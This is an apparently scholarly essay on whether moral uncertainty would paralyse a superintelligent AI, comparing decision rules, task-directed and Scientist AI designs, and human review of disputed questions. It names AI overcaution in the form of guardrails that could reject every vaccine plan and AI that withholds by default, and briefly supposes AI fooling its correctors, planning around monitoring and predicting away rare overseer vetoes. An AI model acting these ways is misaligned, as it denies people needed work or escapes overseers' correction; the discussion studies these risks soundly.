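*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant meal out or on bednets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know how much she owes to distant strangers. Philosophers won't settle that question before she has to decide, and keeping the money would be a third choice, so she needs a way to act despite her doubt.

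On this view, an unsettled value question doesn't give an AI a special reason to abstain. The AI should compare abstaining with its other options. The paralysis objection's premise that the AI always abstains would then be false, even when the stakes are high.

### Three rules

The rules for acting under moral uncertainty all start from credences, the probabilities the AI gives to different moral theories. Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, the AI does whatever the theory with the highest credence permits.

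Expected choiceworthiness also accounts for the stakes. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. The AI multiplies each theory's score for an option by its credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the standard rule where the theories' scores are comparable, because it treats doubts about morality like doubts about facts. People who are unsure whether a beam will hold refuse to stand under it, even if it probably will, because the small chance of a collapse matters so much.

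*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, in which delegates representing different moral theories bargain with each other. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make deals with a small minority.

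In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of all vertebrates matters, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible selects the linguine, at 50%. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and the parliament would probably both select the curry, which few delegates like best but none strongly opposes.

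### The dementia cure under each rule

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.7 in theory A, which judges actions by how well people's lives go, and 0.3 in theory B, which puts great weight on leaving people's characters as they are. The AI could release the dementia cure, release a weaker version that restores slightly less memory but barely affects temperament, or withhold both.

| Option | Theory A (0.7) | Theory B (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
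|---|---|---|---|
| Full cure | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Weaker version | 8 | −2 | 5 |
| Withhold both | −5 | 0 | −3.5 |

The full cure has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects the weaker version. My Favourite Theory selects the full cure, and would do so even if B scored it at −40 million. A strict rule against any option that some theory scores below zero excludes all three options, including withholding the cure.

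The weaker version isn't the best option according to either theory. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Susan has a medicine and doesn't know whether chimpanzee welfare matters. One choice is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. They think she should choose the third, even though she is certain it is wrong. An AI that refused to do anything it was certain was wrong couldn't compromise like this.

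The parliament also selects the weaker version. Without a deal, A's 70 delegates would vote for the full cure and B's 30 for withholding it. They would expect a lottery between the two, worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 by A's scores and −28 by B's. The weaker version is worth 8 by A's scores and −2 by B's, so both sides gain by agreeing to it.

My Favourite Theory ignores stakes and, more strangely, would make the fate of a hundred million patients depend on how finely the AI divides moral theories. Suppose the AI realizes that theory A comes in three slightly different versions and gives each a credence of about 0.23. All three favor the full cure, but B is now the favorite at 0.3, so the AI withholds the cure. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem but still doesn't account for the −40.

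### When an unlikely theory takes over

If we multiply all of B's scores by 20, the expected choiceworthiness of the full cure falls to −233 and that of the weaker version to −6.4, while withholding both stays at −3.5. The rule was meant to prevent paralysis, but it now makes the AI withhold the cure, even though the AI is still 70% confident in a theory that ranks withholding last. Any multiplier above about 15 has the same effect.

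Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with low credence determines a decision because the stakes would be enormous if the theory were true. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate this with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two burning rooms. The first contains a collapsed person. The second has a 50% chance of containing four people, so entering it would save two on average. The robot is 99% confident that it should maximize the expected number of people saved, which scores the first room at −2 and the second at −1. But it has a 1% credence in an absolute duty to help whoever is visibly in danger, which scores the first room at −1,000 and the second at −10,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so the robot saves the one person.

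Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness always has this weakness. A new theory with sufficiently extreme scores can determine an agent's choice, however little credence the agent gives it and whatever theories and options the agent started with.

Infinite scores are a worse problem. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he has a 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong, so the lie has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity. He should also have a tiny credence that letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and some credence that each choice is infinitely right. The expected choiceworthiness of both choices is then undefined, so the rule can't be used to rank them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since going to church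 might lead to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. This is a fair defense of their theory, but it wouldn't help an AI that has to act.

### Comparing theories

Multiplying B's scores by 20 didn't change B's ranking of the options or the relative sizes of the gaps between them. It changed only how those gaps compare with A's, and it isn't obvious what could make one comparison correct.

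MacAskill and colleagues think that it often makes sense to compare how much is at stake under different moral theories. For example, Sophie might believe that her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, then come to doubt it. If she doubts it because it seems arbitrary which people she happens to be related to, she should probably give strangers' welfare the weight she gave her family's. If she just finds equality simpler, she should give her family's welfare the weight she gave strangers'. The two resulting theories rank every option identically, but more is at stake under the first.

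On their account, theory B and a version of B with scores 20 times as large are different theories, and the AI should divide its credence between them. This helps only if it gives almost no credence to very large multiples. Suppose it divides its 0.3 credence in B between the original and a version with scores 1,000 times as large. A credence of less than half a percent in the larger version is enough to make it withhold the cure. A multiplied version of A would favor providing the cure, and no experiment could show which multiple is right.

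For theories that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization, which gives every theory's scores the same spread. The AI divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, about 6.7 for A and 18.4 for B, before weighting them by credence. The totals are 0.40 for the full cure, 0.81 for the weaker version and −0.53 for withholding both. Multiplying B's scores by 20 also multiplies their standard deviation by 20, so the totals don't change.

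But suppose the AI notices that it could put the full cure in the water supply. A scores this at −10 and B at −2,000, so it would never be chosen under either theory. Including this option still widens the spread of B's scores so much that B's objection to the ordinary release almost disappears. The totals become 0.81 for the full cure and 0.66 for the weaker version, so the AI releases the full cure. Letting a much worse option affect the decision in this way would be a serious flaw in a superintelligence, because it could always think of such an option.

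Szabo and colleagues propose ignoring extreme scores instead. One method discards the highest and lowest scores up to a fixed share of the credence, and another selects the option with the highest median score. They prove that the median is never fanatical. However, under the median method, a theory with more than half the credence decides everything, so the AI would release the full cure whatever B's scores were. They suspect that discarding a moderate share is the best compromise. If the share were 10%, B would keep its influence, and multiplying its scores by 20 would again make the AI withhold the cure.

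| Rule | Original scores | B's scores × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar anything that some theory scores below zero | Bars all three | Bars all three |
| My Favourite Theory | Full cure | Full cure |
| Highest median | Full cure | Full cure |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Weaker version | Withhold both |
| Variance normalization | Weaker version | Weaker version |
| Moral parliament | Weaker version | Weaker version |

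The parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory's number of delegates doesn't depend on how high its scores are. But if three theories have equal credence, the parliament may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can also make a series of separate decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. Newberry and Ord regard this kind of inconsistency as almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They also admit that fully specifying the parliament's procedures may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

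### Agents that use these rules

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built some of these rules into small artificial agents and trained them in grid worlds where a runaway trolley was about to hit several people. An agent could do nothing, divert the trolley toward someone else or, in some versions, push a large man in front of it. Of the two moral theories involved, one counted all harm and the other counted only harm that the agent caused.

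In one method, each theory had an equal budget of votes and learned to spend it strategically. When the agent faced a single trolley, the theory with the higher credence always determined its choice, however many people were on the track. The agent also almost never chose a compromise that diverted the trolley toward two people.

Variance normalization did better on both counts. The agent took the compromise when the credences were close, and stepped in more readily as the number of people at risk grew. But it had the water-supply problem. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that both theories rejected, the agent let the trolley hit the larger group more often. Removing the doomsday option would have fixed this case, but they couldn't see how to do the same in more complicated ones.

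*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. For each possible outcome, the planner checks whether, in hindsight, another plan had a smaller chance of violating a moral theory. It selects the plan least likely to lead to this kind of regret.

When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner recommended that Hal steal the insulin, with an 11% chance of regret. Adding an absolute ban on theft at the same rank didn't change the plan but raised the chance of regret to 24%. When Carla's welfare came first, the planner recommended that Hal wait at home, because any risk to her was unacceptable. The planner can recommend the least bad plan even when every plan violates some theory. Kolker and colleagues note that an earlier system might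 return no plan in that case. The ranking of theories still determined whether Hal stole the insulin, and Kolker and colleagues leave that ranking to owners, regulators or the people affected.

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) train an agent to do its task, then refine it with moral feedback from a language model instead of a person. This saves people from scoring every action by hand, but it leaves the weighing of moral theories to the language model.

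An AI could also adjust its credences to suit the situation. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that an AI should rely less on a theory about consequences when it can't predict them well. Suppose such a theory scores two plans at 10 and 9, and a theory about duties scores them at 2 and 1, so the first plan scores higher on both. The AI can't predict the first plan's effects, so it cuts its credence in the theory about consequences to 0.1 for that plan but keeps it at 0.5 for the other, with the remaining credence going to the theory about duties. The totals are 2.8 and 5, and the AI chooses the second plan even though it scores lower on both theories. Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of rules can produce this result, but they don't think it is necessarily a mistake. The choice would at least be difficult to explain to the people affected.

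In the trolley and insulin experiments, the researchers wrote the theories and scores themselves. The results show how the rules behave once someone has supplied the scores, but nobody knows how to find the right scores for a dementia cure.

### Hard choices

All these rules except the strict ban assume that the AI can rank its options overall. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices have no such ranking. Suppose someone could become either an excellent clarinetist or an excellent philosopher, and neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the clarinetist would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Chang would call the two careers "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal.

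According to Chang, an AI that forces a ranking on such options distorts the values involved. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that AI should learn to recognize hard choices and present them to people. A person can then commit to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her example of someone choosing Tom, Dick or Harry as a life partner. Committing to Harry creates a reason that makes him the best choice, and someone who drifts into living with him lacks that reason. Chang also argued in the New Statesman that an AI can't learn exactly what people have committed to by watching their behavior.

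Even an AI that knows every fact and has read all of moral philosophy can have a good reason to ask people what they want. A woman in early dementia, for example, might commit herself either to recovering her memory, whatever happens to her ambition, or to keeping the character she has. Until she does, there may be no right answer for the AI to predict.

However, parity doesn't by itself favor withholding the cure, because if the two options are on a par, releasing it is no more of a mistake than withholding it. Not everyone can commit, either. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to, and the people of a city can't in the minute before its power grid fails.

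Economists would describe the clarinetist's preferences as incomplete, because she neither prefers one career nor regards them as equal. An AI could have incomplete preferences too, for example by ranking one option above another only when all its theories agree. In the dementia case, it would not rank any of the three options above another, because A and B put them in opposite orders. The lack of a ranking shows that the choice is hard but doesn't settle what the AI should do. Its designers would have to decide whether it falls back on its default or picks any of the three.

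Ignoring incomplete preferences can also make an AI less willing to ask. Developers who ask people to compare two answers usually don't let them say that they can't choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an AI, since they may choose differently the next time. An AI that is confident about what people want and considers them irrational has less reason to defer to them. Letting people answer "I can't choose" would remove this source of apparent irrationality.

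Recognizing hard choices may require a different kind of AI. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built to optimize several objectives at once can't identify incommensurable options, and that keeping a person involved isn't enough in many settings. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) provides some evidence about current methods. It gave language models dilemmas about who should receive a scarce kidney, with the option of flipping a coin, and they expressed indecision much less often than people did. Such models probably wouldn't hesitate over the dementia cure either.

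### Does the rule answer the question?

Giving theory A a credence of 0.7 already partly answers the question that the AI was supposed to leave open. It also isn't always clear what the 0.7 means. Szabo and colleagues treat a credence as the level of support for a theory in society, which makes the rule similar to an election, although no one has voted. If human values don't yet determine an answer, the 0.7 may not be a probability of anything.

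The list of theories is also open to dispute. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) objects that designs tied to one family of ethical theories assume that family is right. It proposes an agent that acts on particular moral reasons, as people often do, but someone has to choose the hierarchy of reasons the agent relies on. Choosing between expected choiceworthiness and a parliament also requires a value judgment. An AI could divide its credence between the two rules, but it would then need another rule to combine them.

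Supporters can reply that abstaining isn't neutral either, and that an AI that compares options at least considers the harm of withholding the cure. Designers could also give withholding extra points for its option value, since it keeps the choice open. With the original scores, this bonus would have to exceed 8.5 points to outweigh the weaker version's advantage. But people who disagree about the cure would probably also disagree about how large the bonus should be.

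An AI could use these rules more modestly, to look for options that do well whatever the disputed numbers are. The weaker version has the highest expected choiceworthiness whether B's scores are an eighth of their original size or 15 times as large. With the original scores, it also comes first for any credence in B between about 5% and 87%. Disagreement within these ranges wouldn't change the AI's choice. If the best option depended on which plausible numbers it used, the AI could ask people. It would still need to judge which numbers are plausible, but people may agree on that more easily than on an exact figure.

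Credences based on public opinion have another weakness in this case. The full cure might lead patients to think that B gives too much weight to character. If a hundred million of them changed their minds, the AI's own action would have raised its credence in A. The AI should not count this increase as evidence that releasing the cure was right.

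## Does giving a superintelligence only narrow tasks avoid paralysis?

An AI needs a rule for combining moral theories only if it has to decide what is worth doing. People could make that decision themselves and give the AI one job at a time. A superintelligence that ran the world would face unsettled value questions everywhere, but one that designed water pumps might go months without facing any. The first premise of the paralysis objection, that almost every consequential action raises such a question, would then be false of the AI's work.

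Yudkowsky calls such a system a task-directed AI. People give it orders, and Arbital describes each order as something the AI can finish with limited effort and resources. If someone asks it to paint a car pink, it paints that car and stops. It can ask questions before and during the task. Bostrom calls the opposite a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals by itself and so would have to decide whether people should paint cars at all.

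### Why a bounded task might need less knowledge of values

A Sovereign's goals could lead it to act in any part of life, so it would need to know nearly everything people care about. An AI that only has to cure one kind of cancer needs to know much less. It must know that the patients should survive and that it shouldn't poison their neighbors, but it can do the job without a view on how to balance liberty against equality. Arbital suggests that describing a safe cure for cancer would still be difficult, but might be simpler than describing everything people value.

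Even if an AI's goal has an end, its designers would also have to limit its effort. Suppose an AI scores 1 if it produces a million doses of a vaccine and 0 if it doesn't. It can never score more than 1, but it can always make success slightly more certain, perhaps by buying a second factory in case the first burns down and then hiring guards for both. Its designers could, for example, have it accept any plan with a 99% chance of success. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes "taskishness", in which the AI tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization.

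A task-directed AI also needs less power than a Sovereign, which would presumably improve itself as much as it could. But it is hard to make an AI weak in only some subjects. A general AI doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for thinking about planes, so engineers can't build one module well and the other badly. The training that makes an AI good at planning a factory might also make it good at planning a coup.

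These limits follow from the minimality principle. Arbital's *Minimality principle* assumes that any extra power in the first advanced AI brings extra danger. The AI should therefore carry out the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking, which may not be the plan whose actions look safest. The article concerns an AI that must stop later AIs from destroying the world, but the principle also applies to ordinary work. To slow an epidemic, for instance, an AI could breed a weakened virus for a vaccine or write messages that persuade people to stay home. The principle favors the vaccine, even though the messages look gentler, because the vaccine mostly requires biology, while writing the messages well requires learning how to influence millions of people. Within a task, the AI could search freely for biological solutions but would need permission to search every field it knows.

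Some designers would go further and forbid the AI to model human minds in any detail, however well it understands the physical world. Such an AI would be bad at manipulating people, but also bad at predicting which of its choices they would disagree about, so it wouldn't know when to ask. This is awkward for value conservatism, because the understanding an AI needs to respect people's disagreements may also let it exploit those disagreements.

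### Services, bounded systems and a scientist

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that anyone needs a single AI that does everything. He describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform some kind of task, such as translation or engineering design. One service develops new ones, so the collection could eventually cover nearly everything a superintelligent agent could do. Models that predict what people would approve of help guide the work.

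Supporters of bounded AI, a more restrictive proposal, want systems strong enough in one domain to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, but too weak in other abilities to cause a catastrophe. People should also be able to interrupt such a system once they notice something going wrong. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. The proposal excludes domains where mistakes could be disastrous and people don't yet understand the dangers well.

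In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence with goals and the ability to act. They propose Scientist AI, which keeps the intelligence but restricts goals and the ability to act. It estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It can identify which experiment would be most informative for a researcher, or check whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

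| Design | Scope | Who sets the goals | Where value judgments enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-directed AI | One bounded task at a time | Users | The order, and the answers to the AI's questions |
| AI services | One kind of task per service, but nearly all tasks together | Clients and developers | The choice of services, and the models of approval |
| Bounded AI | One well-understood domain | Developers and users | The decision about what damage is unacceptable |
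| Scientist AI | Almost any question, but very few actions | Whoever asks the questions or builds the surrounding software | The definition of harm, and the limit on risk |

### What the Scientist AI proof covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of Scientist AI, along with a proof about hidden goals. The training process never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. It also labels most of the training text as claims that somebody made, so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

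Their theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R and C are defined by sorting untrained predictors into groups whose members perform about equally well on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

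Bengio and colleagues can't calculate either number in practice, but they argue that both are small because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For 100 users to be harmed, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so this figure only illustrates why they expect R to be tiny.

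The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

Value questions can remain unsettled even when an AI has no hidden goals and makes no errors. An honest predictor could work out exactly how many people each of two vaccines would save, and people might still disagree about which one to make. Bengio and colleagues don't expect the predictor to settle such disputes. Its data would record that somebody said "torture is wrong", and they say there is no guarantee that it would converge on the moral truth.

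The system still needs value judgments to decide what to release. A guardrail compares the probability p of a harmful event if the system gives an answer with the probability if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by at least a set threshold. Suppose an answer about growing a virus would raise the probability of a deliberate outbreak from one in a million to three in a million. The log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so the guardrail would withhold the answer if the threshold were 1 but not if it were 2.

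People have to choose both the limit and the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the event a "normative decision" and don't try to make it. They also warn that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of the event by 0.1 and the increases added up, a one-in-a-million chance would become about 2%.

*AI Safety* (2026) applies the same method to agents. When an agent proposes a software patch, separate software compares the predicted risks with thresholds that people set in advance. This works best when people agree on what counts as damage.

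### One task from start to finish

Suppose a health ministry tells a task-directed AI to design a cheap vaccine against a deadly virus and plan its production. The task is fairly narrow, and hardly anyone would dispute its aim.

The first difficulty is the word "cheap". The AI finds one design that costs $1 a dose but has to stay deeply frozen, and another that costs $3 and keeps in an ordinary refrigerator. The ministry has $30 million, enough to protect either 30 million people in cities that have the right freezers or 10 million people in villages. If the virus would kill one in 1,000 people in the cities and two in 1,000 in the villages, and both vaccines always work, the frozen one saves 30,000 lives and the other saves 20,000. But the frozen one leaves the villages with nothing, and the ministry may not have realized that it was choosing between the cities and the villages.

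Next, the AI has to decide how to grow the virus. Manufacturers make some existing vaccines in cells descended from fetuses aborted in the 1960s, and some people object to this on moral grounds. Other cells might work, but switching could add a year.

Researchers could test the vaccine by giving it to volunteers and then deliberately infecting them, which would give an answer much sooner than waiting for people to catch the virus. Informed people disagree about whether this is acceptable, even when the volunteers consent. A more intelligent AI may still be unable to skip the tests. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where AI can check a huge number of candidate solutions at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik envisages scientists choosing which experiments to pursue,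 so they could also decide whether to infect anyone.

The production plan involves more than engineering because the factory can't make enough doses for everyone in the first year. Children and older people need different doses, so the AI can't finish the plan without deciding how many of each to make. Suppose a million doses would save either 500 older people with about ten years left to live or 150 children with about 70. Making the older people's dose would save more lives but fewer years of life, about 5,000 instead of 10,500.

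Finally, the ministry wants to publish the plan so that poorer countries can make the vaccine themselves. The plan explains how to grow large amounts of the virus, which would also help someone who wanted to spread it.

The narrow task has therefore raised five unsettled value questions. Nobody will argue about most of the AI's thousands of other decisions, such as those about proteins, temperatures and valves. The AI could develop both designs as far as possible and send the ministry all five questions together. The ministry would only have to decide what to do about freezers, cells, volunteers, doses and publication, not explain what a good society is. This is an advantage over a Sovereign, and it should prevent paralysis if the ministry answers.

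Arbital lists queries among the advantages of a task-directed AI, but adds that they help only if the AI recognizes that a situation is ambiguous. An AI that took "cheap" literally would choose the frozen vaccine without asking. Yudkowsky recommends that researchers think about Sovereigns first and list all the problems, since it is easy to overlook some of them when thinking only about tasks. The ministry could similarly consider what an AI would need to know if it were responsible for the whole country's health.

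A strict guardrail could still bring back paralysis. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal would let a system reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible interpretations of a safety rule. This is sensible if people might have worded the rule badly. But if "harm" could plausibly include using the fetal cells, infecting volunteers or leaving out the villages, the guardrail might reject every version of the plan. The 2026 paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option. It says that cases where silence carries risks need separate analysis, and an epidemic is clearly such a case.

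### Side effects and the strawberry

Critics of task-directed AI doubt that it can avoid side effects without knowing what people value. A vaccine factory, for example, slightly warms the river beside it, takes up a field and puts a coffin maker out of business. If an AI measures every physical change in the same way, it will treat moving a thousand tons of sand as worse than killing somebody. Someone has to tell it which changes matter if it is to count only those.

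In the comments on Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to predict everything people would regard as harm, because it can avoid unnecessary effects and report the large ones it expects so that people can check them. This would lead to some needless checks, but he thought teaching an AI to do this would be much easier than teaching it all of human value. Christiano saw little hope of formulating "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call a harm.

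Yudkowsky's reply seems good enough for many tasks, since a rough idea of what counts as a large effect can be enough to decide what to report. It works less well for the choice of vaccine, because the effect on the villages comes from something the AI fails to do, and so might not show up as a side effect at all.

Another suggestion is to restrict what the AI thinks about. An AI that considers only the molecules in one vat doesn't need a definition of harm to stay out of politics. Its work could still affect the outside world, for example if the vat overheated or leaked. But people could watch for heat and leaks, and an AI that never thinks about people can't plan around their monitoring.

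Some alignment researchers suspect that a user's values would be easier to specify than a safe small task. A standard example of a small task is putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Defining "undesirable" would take an enormous amount of detail, whereas "do what this person wants" might have a short mathematical definition. If the person's preferences form a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome, the AI only has to find that function and maximize it.

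But a concept that is easy to define can still be hard to learn. The AI would have to infer the person's preferences from familiar situations and apply them to unfamiliar ones, and it could fool the people meant to correct it. The person may also have no complete preference function. The Americans in the survey about communist journalists didn't have one, so an AI would have had to invent it. Even a perfect account of the health minister's values wouldn't determine what the villages are owed.

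### Who gives the orders?

A task-directed AI leaves value judgments to its users, who may use it to impose those judgments on everyone else. Arbital calls this moral hazard. Users face this temptation for as long as they use the AI, whereas a Sovereign's builders face it mainly while they are building it.

The order can be small and ordinary. A government could ask for a drug that makes prisoners calmer, then for a cheaper version, then for a way to add it to drinking water. Each task has a clear end and needs only limited resources. An AI that treated an order as settling every value question would do all three.

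Tools that only answer questions have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could use Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or write propaganda. A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. Drexler also lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services.

Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers, but they stress that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. One harmful event they discuss is the concentration of money, computing power or political influence in a single actor's hands. A guardrail could check for this, but someone would first have to decide how much influence is too much, and the people with the most influence may choose the limit. A more obedient AI would ask fewer questions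 and so be less prone to paralysis, but it would also be more useful to a dictator.

### Are narrow systems what people build?

Narrow systems may also be less useful. Bounded AI's supporters find it especially hard to separate beneficial abilities from dangerous ones in medical research, so their rules might exclude the vaccine task altogether. Drexler, however, argues that many services together can do what a general agent does, and that general agents would offer no compelling additional value.

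But dividing the work could make disputed choices harder to see. Suppose one service designs the cheapest vaccine, which must be kept frozen, and another plans its delivery. The design service has no information about the villages without freezers, and the delivery service treats freezers as a fixed requirement. Both do their jobs correctly, but neither job includes considering whether those villages should go without the vaccine. A person or another service would have to review the whole project to notice that choice.

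Developers are building general agents. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) presents a Google research agent that tackled 107 published problems in areas including robotics, speech, neuroscience and game theory. It beat the best human result on 86 of them and wrote a paper about each success. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents, about two-thirds of them on Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models. People supplied the topics, budgets and hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents produced 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

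These agents count against Drexler's expectation that specialized services would make general ones unnecessary. But the people running them still chose the topics, so a general AI can do bounded work without becoming a Sovereign. The paralysis objection depends more on what the AI is assigned to do than on how broad its abilities are. A general model designing a water pump needn't face more unsettled value questions than a specialized one would.

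The difference matters more for safety, because a model that can only design pumps can't write propaganda, while a general model might as soon as someone changes its instructions. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting an agent's actions to its domain, such as operating a drug-discovery robot. A hospital could do this with a general agent by giving it access to the laboratory but not to email or payments. The agent would still have its other abilities, so the hospital would rely on those access controls to keep the task narrow.

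## Can people decide the questions the AI leaves open?

The health ministry could answer the AI's five questions about the vaccine because it had only one project to think about, but a superintelligence might run thousands at once. Under the residue proposal, it would do everything undisputed and pass only the unsettled value questions to people. Unlike a task-directed AI, it wouldn't need an order for each job. It also wouldn't answer the value questions itself, as an AI that averages over moral theories would. If people answer them, the work gets done, and the paralysis objection's third premise is false.

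The procedure has four steps:

1. The AI detects that an action depends on an unsettled value question.
2. It presents the options to whoever has authority over the question.
3. It waits, and follows its default in the meantime.
4. It carries out the answer.

Suppose the AI invents a pill that cures chronic nightmares by ending dreams altogether. It can finish the chemistry by itself, then ask the health ministry whether doctors may prescribe the pill. The ministry might prefer an option that the AI didn't list, such as a three-month course for people with severe trauma. People therefore need to be able to change the options as well as choose among them. Similarly, Amazon's platform for AI agents lets a person either confirm a proposed action or take back control and change its details, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

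### How many people would it take?

Suppose the AI makes ten million decisions a day and 0.1% of them depend on an unsettled value question. People would have 10,000 questions to answer every day. At ten minutes each, this would take about 1,670 hours, or about 210 people working eight-hour days. Many town councils employ more people than that. But the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so an AI that made ten billion decisions a day would need about 210,000.

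Mistakes in the first step could add far more work. If the AI also flagged 1% of the undisputed decisions, people would receive nearly 110,000 questions a day, and ten in every eleven would be unnecessary. The staff would have to grow to about 2,300. Developers could make the AI flag fewer decisions, but it would then miss some disputed ones and go ahead without asking, so people might never find out.

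Many of the questions would be repeats. Once the ministry has decided who may take the nightmare pill, the AI doesn't have to ask about each prescription. If every answer covered 100 decisions, about two people could handle the original 10,000 questions. But people should probably spend more than ten minutes on an answer that covers so many decisions. If an assembly of 100 citizens spent ten eight-hour days on the dementia cure, that one question would take 8,000 person-hours.

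The assembly would also need advice. It might ask an AI to predict the politics of a more trusting society, and the AI might have to ask which political changes count as harmful. This is why Christiano feared that human effort could grow exponentially. If each question raises an average of *r* new ones, people never finish when *r* is 1 or more. When *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original number, which is twice as many questions when *r* is 0.5 and ten times as many when *r* is 0.9.

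### Could the AI predict the answers?

In his discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, Christiano proposed that the AI ask people only occasionally. He starts with an AI that behaves safely as long as it consults people, then modifies it to consult them with a small probability. The rest of the time, it predicts their reply and acts as if they had given it. If the probability were 1%, people would have to answer only about 100 of the 10,000 questions each day.

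Christiano claimed that the modified AI would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original AI would have failed too. He thought most wrong predictions would do little harm. An AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user won't give an order that leads to the user's death. He conceded that even the best predictor sometimes makes mistakes. He set aside the danger that the AI might suspect it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to take the user's place, and so predict bizarre replies.

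Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the claim about catastrophic failures. He also conceded that if an AI could reliably predict its orders, removing most of the human involvement would be much easier than building the AI. But he expected that most AIs worth building would predict badly at the most critical moments. In his example, a person can look inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which contains white ones. The prediction is reasonable given what the AI has seen, but the person can easily see that it is wrong.

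Yudkowsky also worried about important replies that people rarely give. Suppose a reviewer would veto 1% of the AI's proposals. Approval is the most likely reply to each proposal taken separately, so an AI that always predicted the most likely reply might never predict a veto, even though the reviewer would have issued about 100 a day. Checking 1% of the predictions would soon reveal an error this common, but a single disastrous prediction would have a 99% chance of going unchecked. The AI would therefore have to ask about its most consequential decisions every time, however confident it was.

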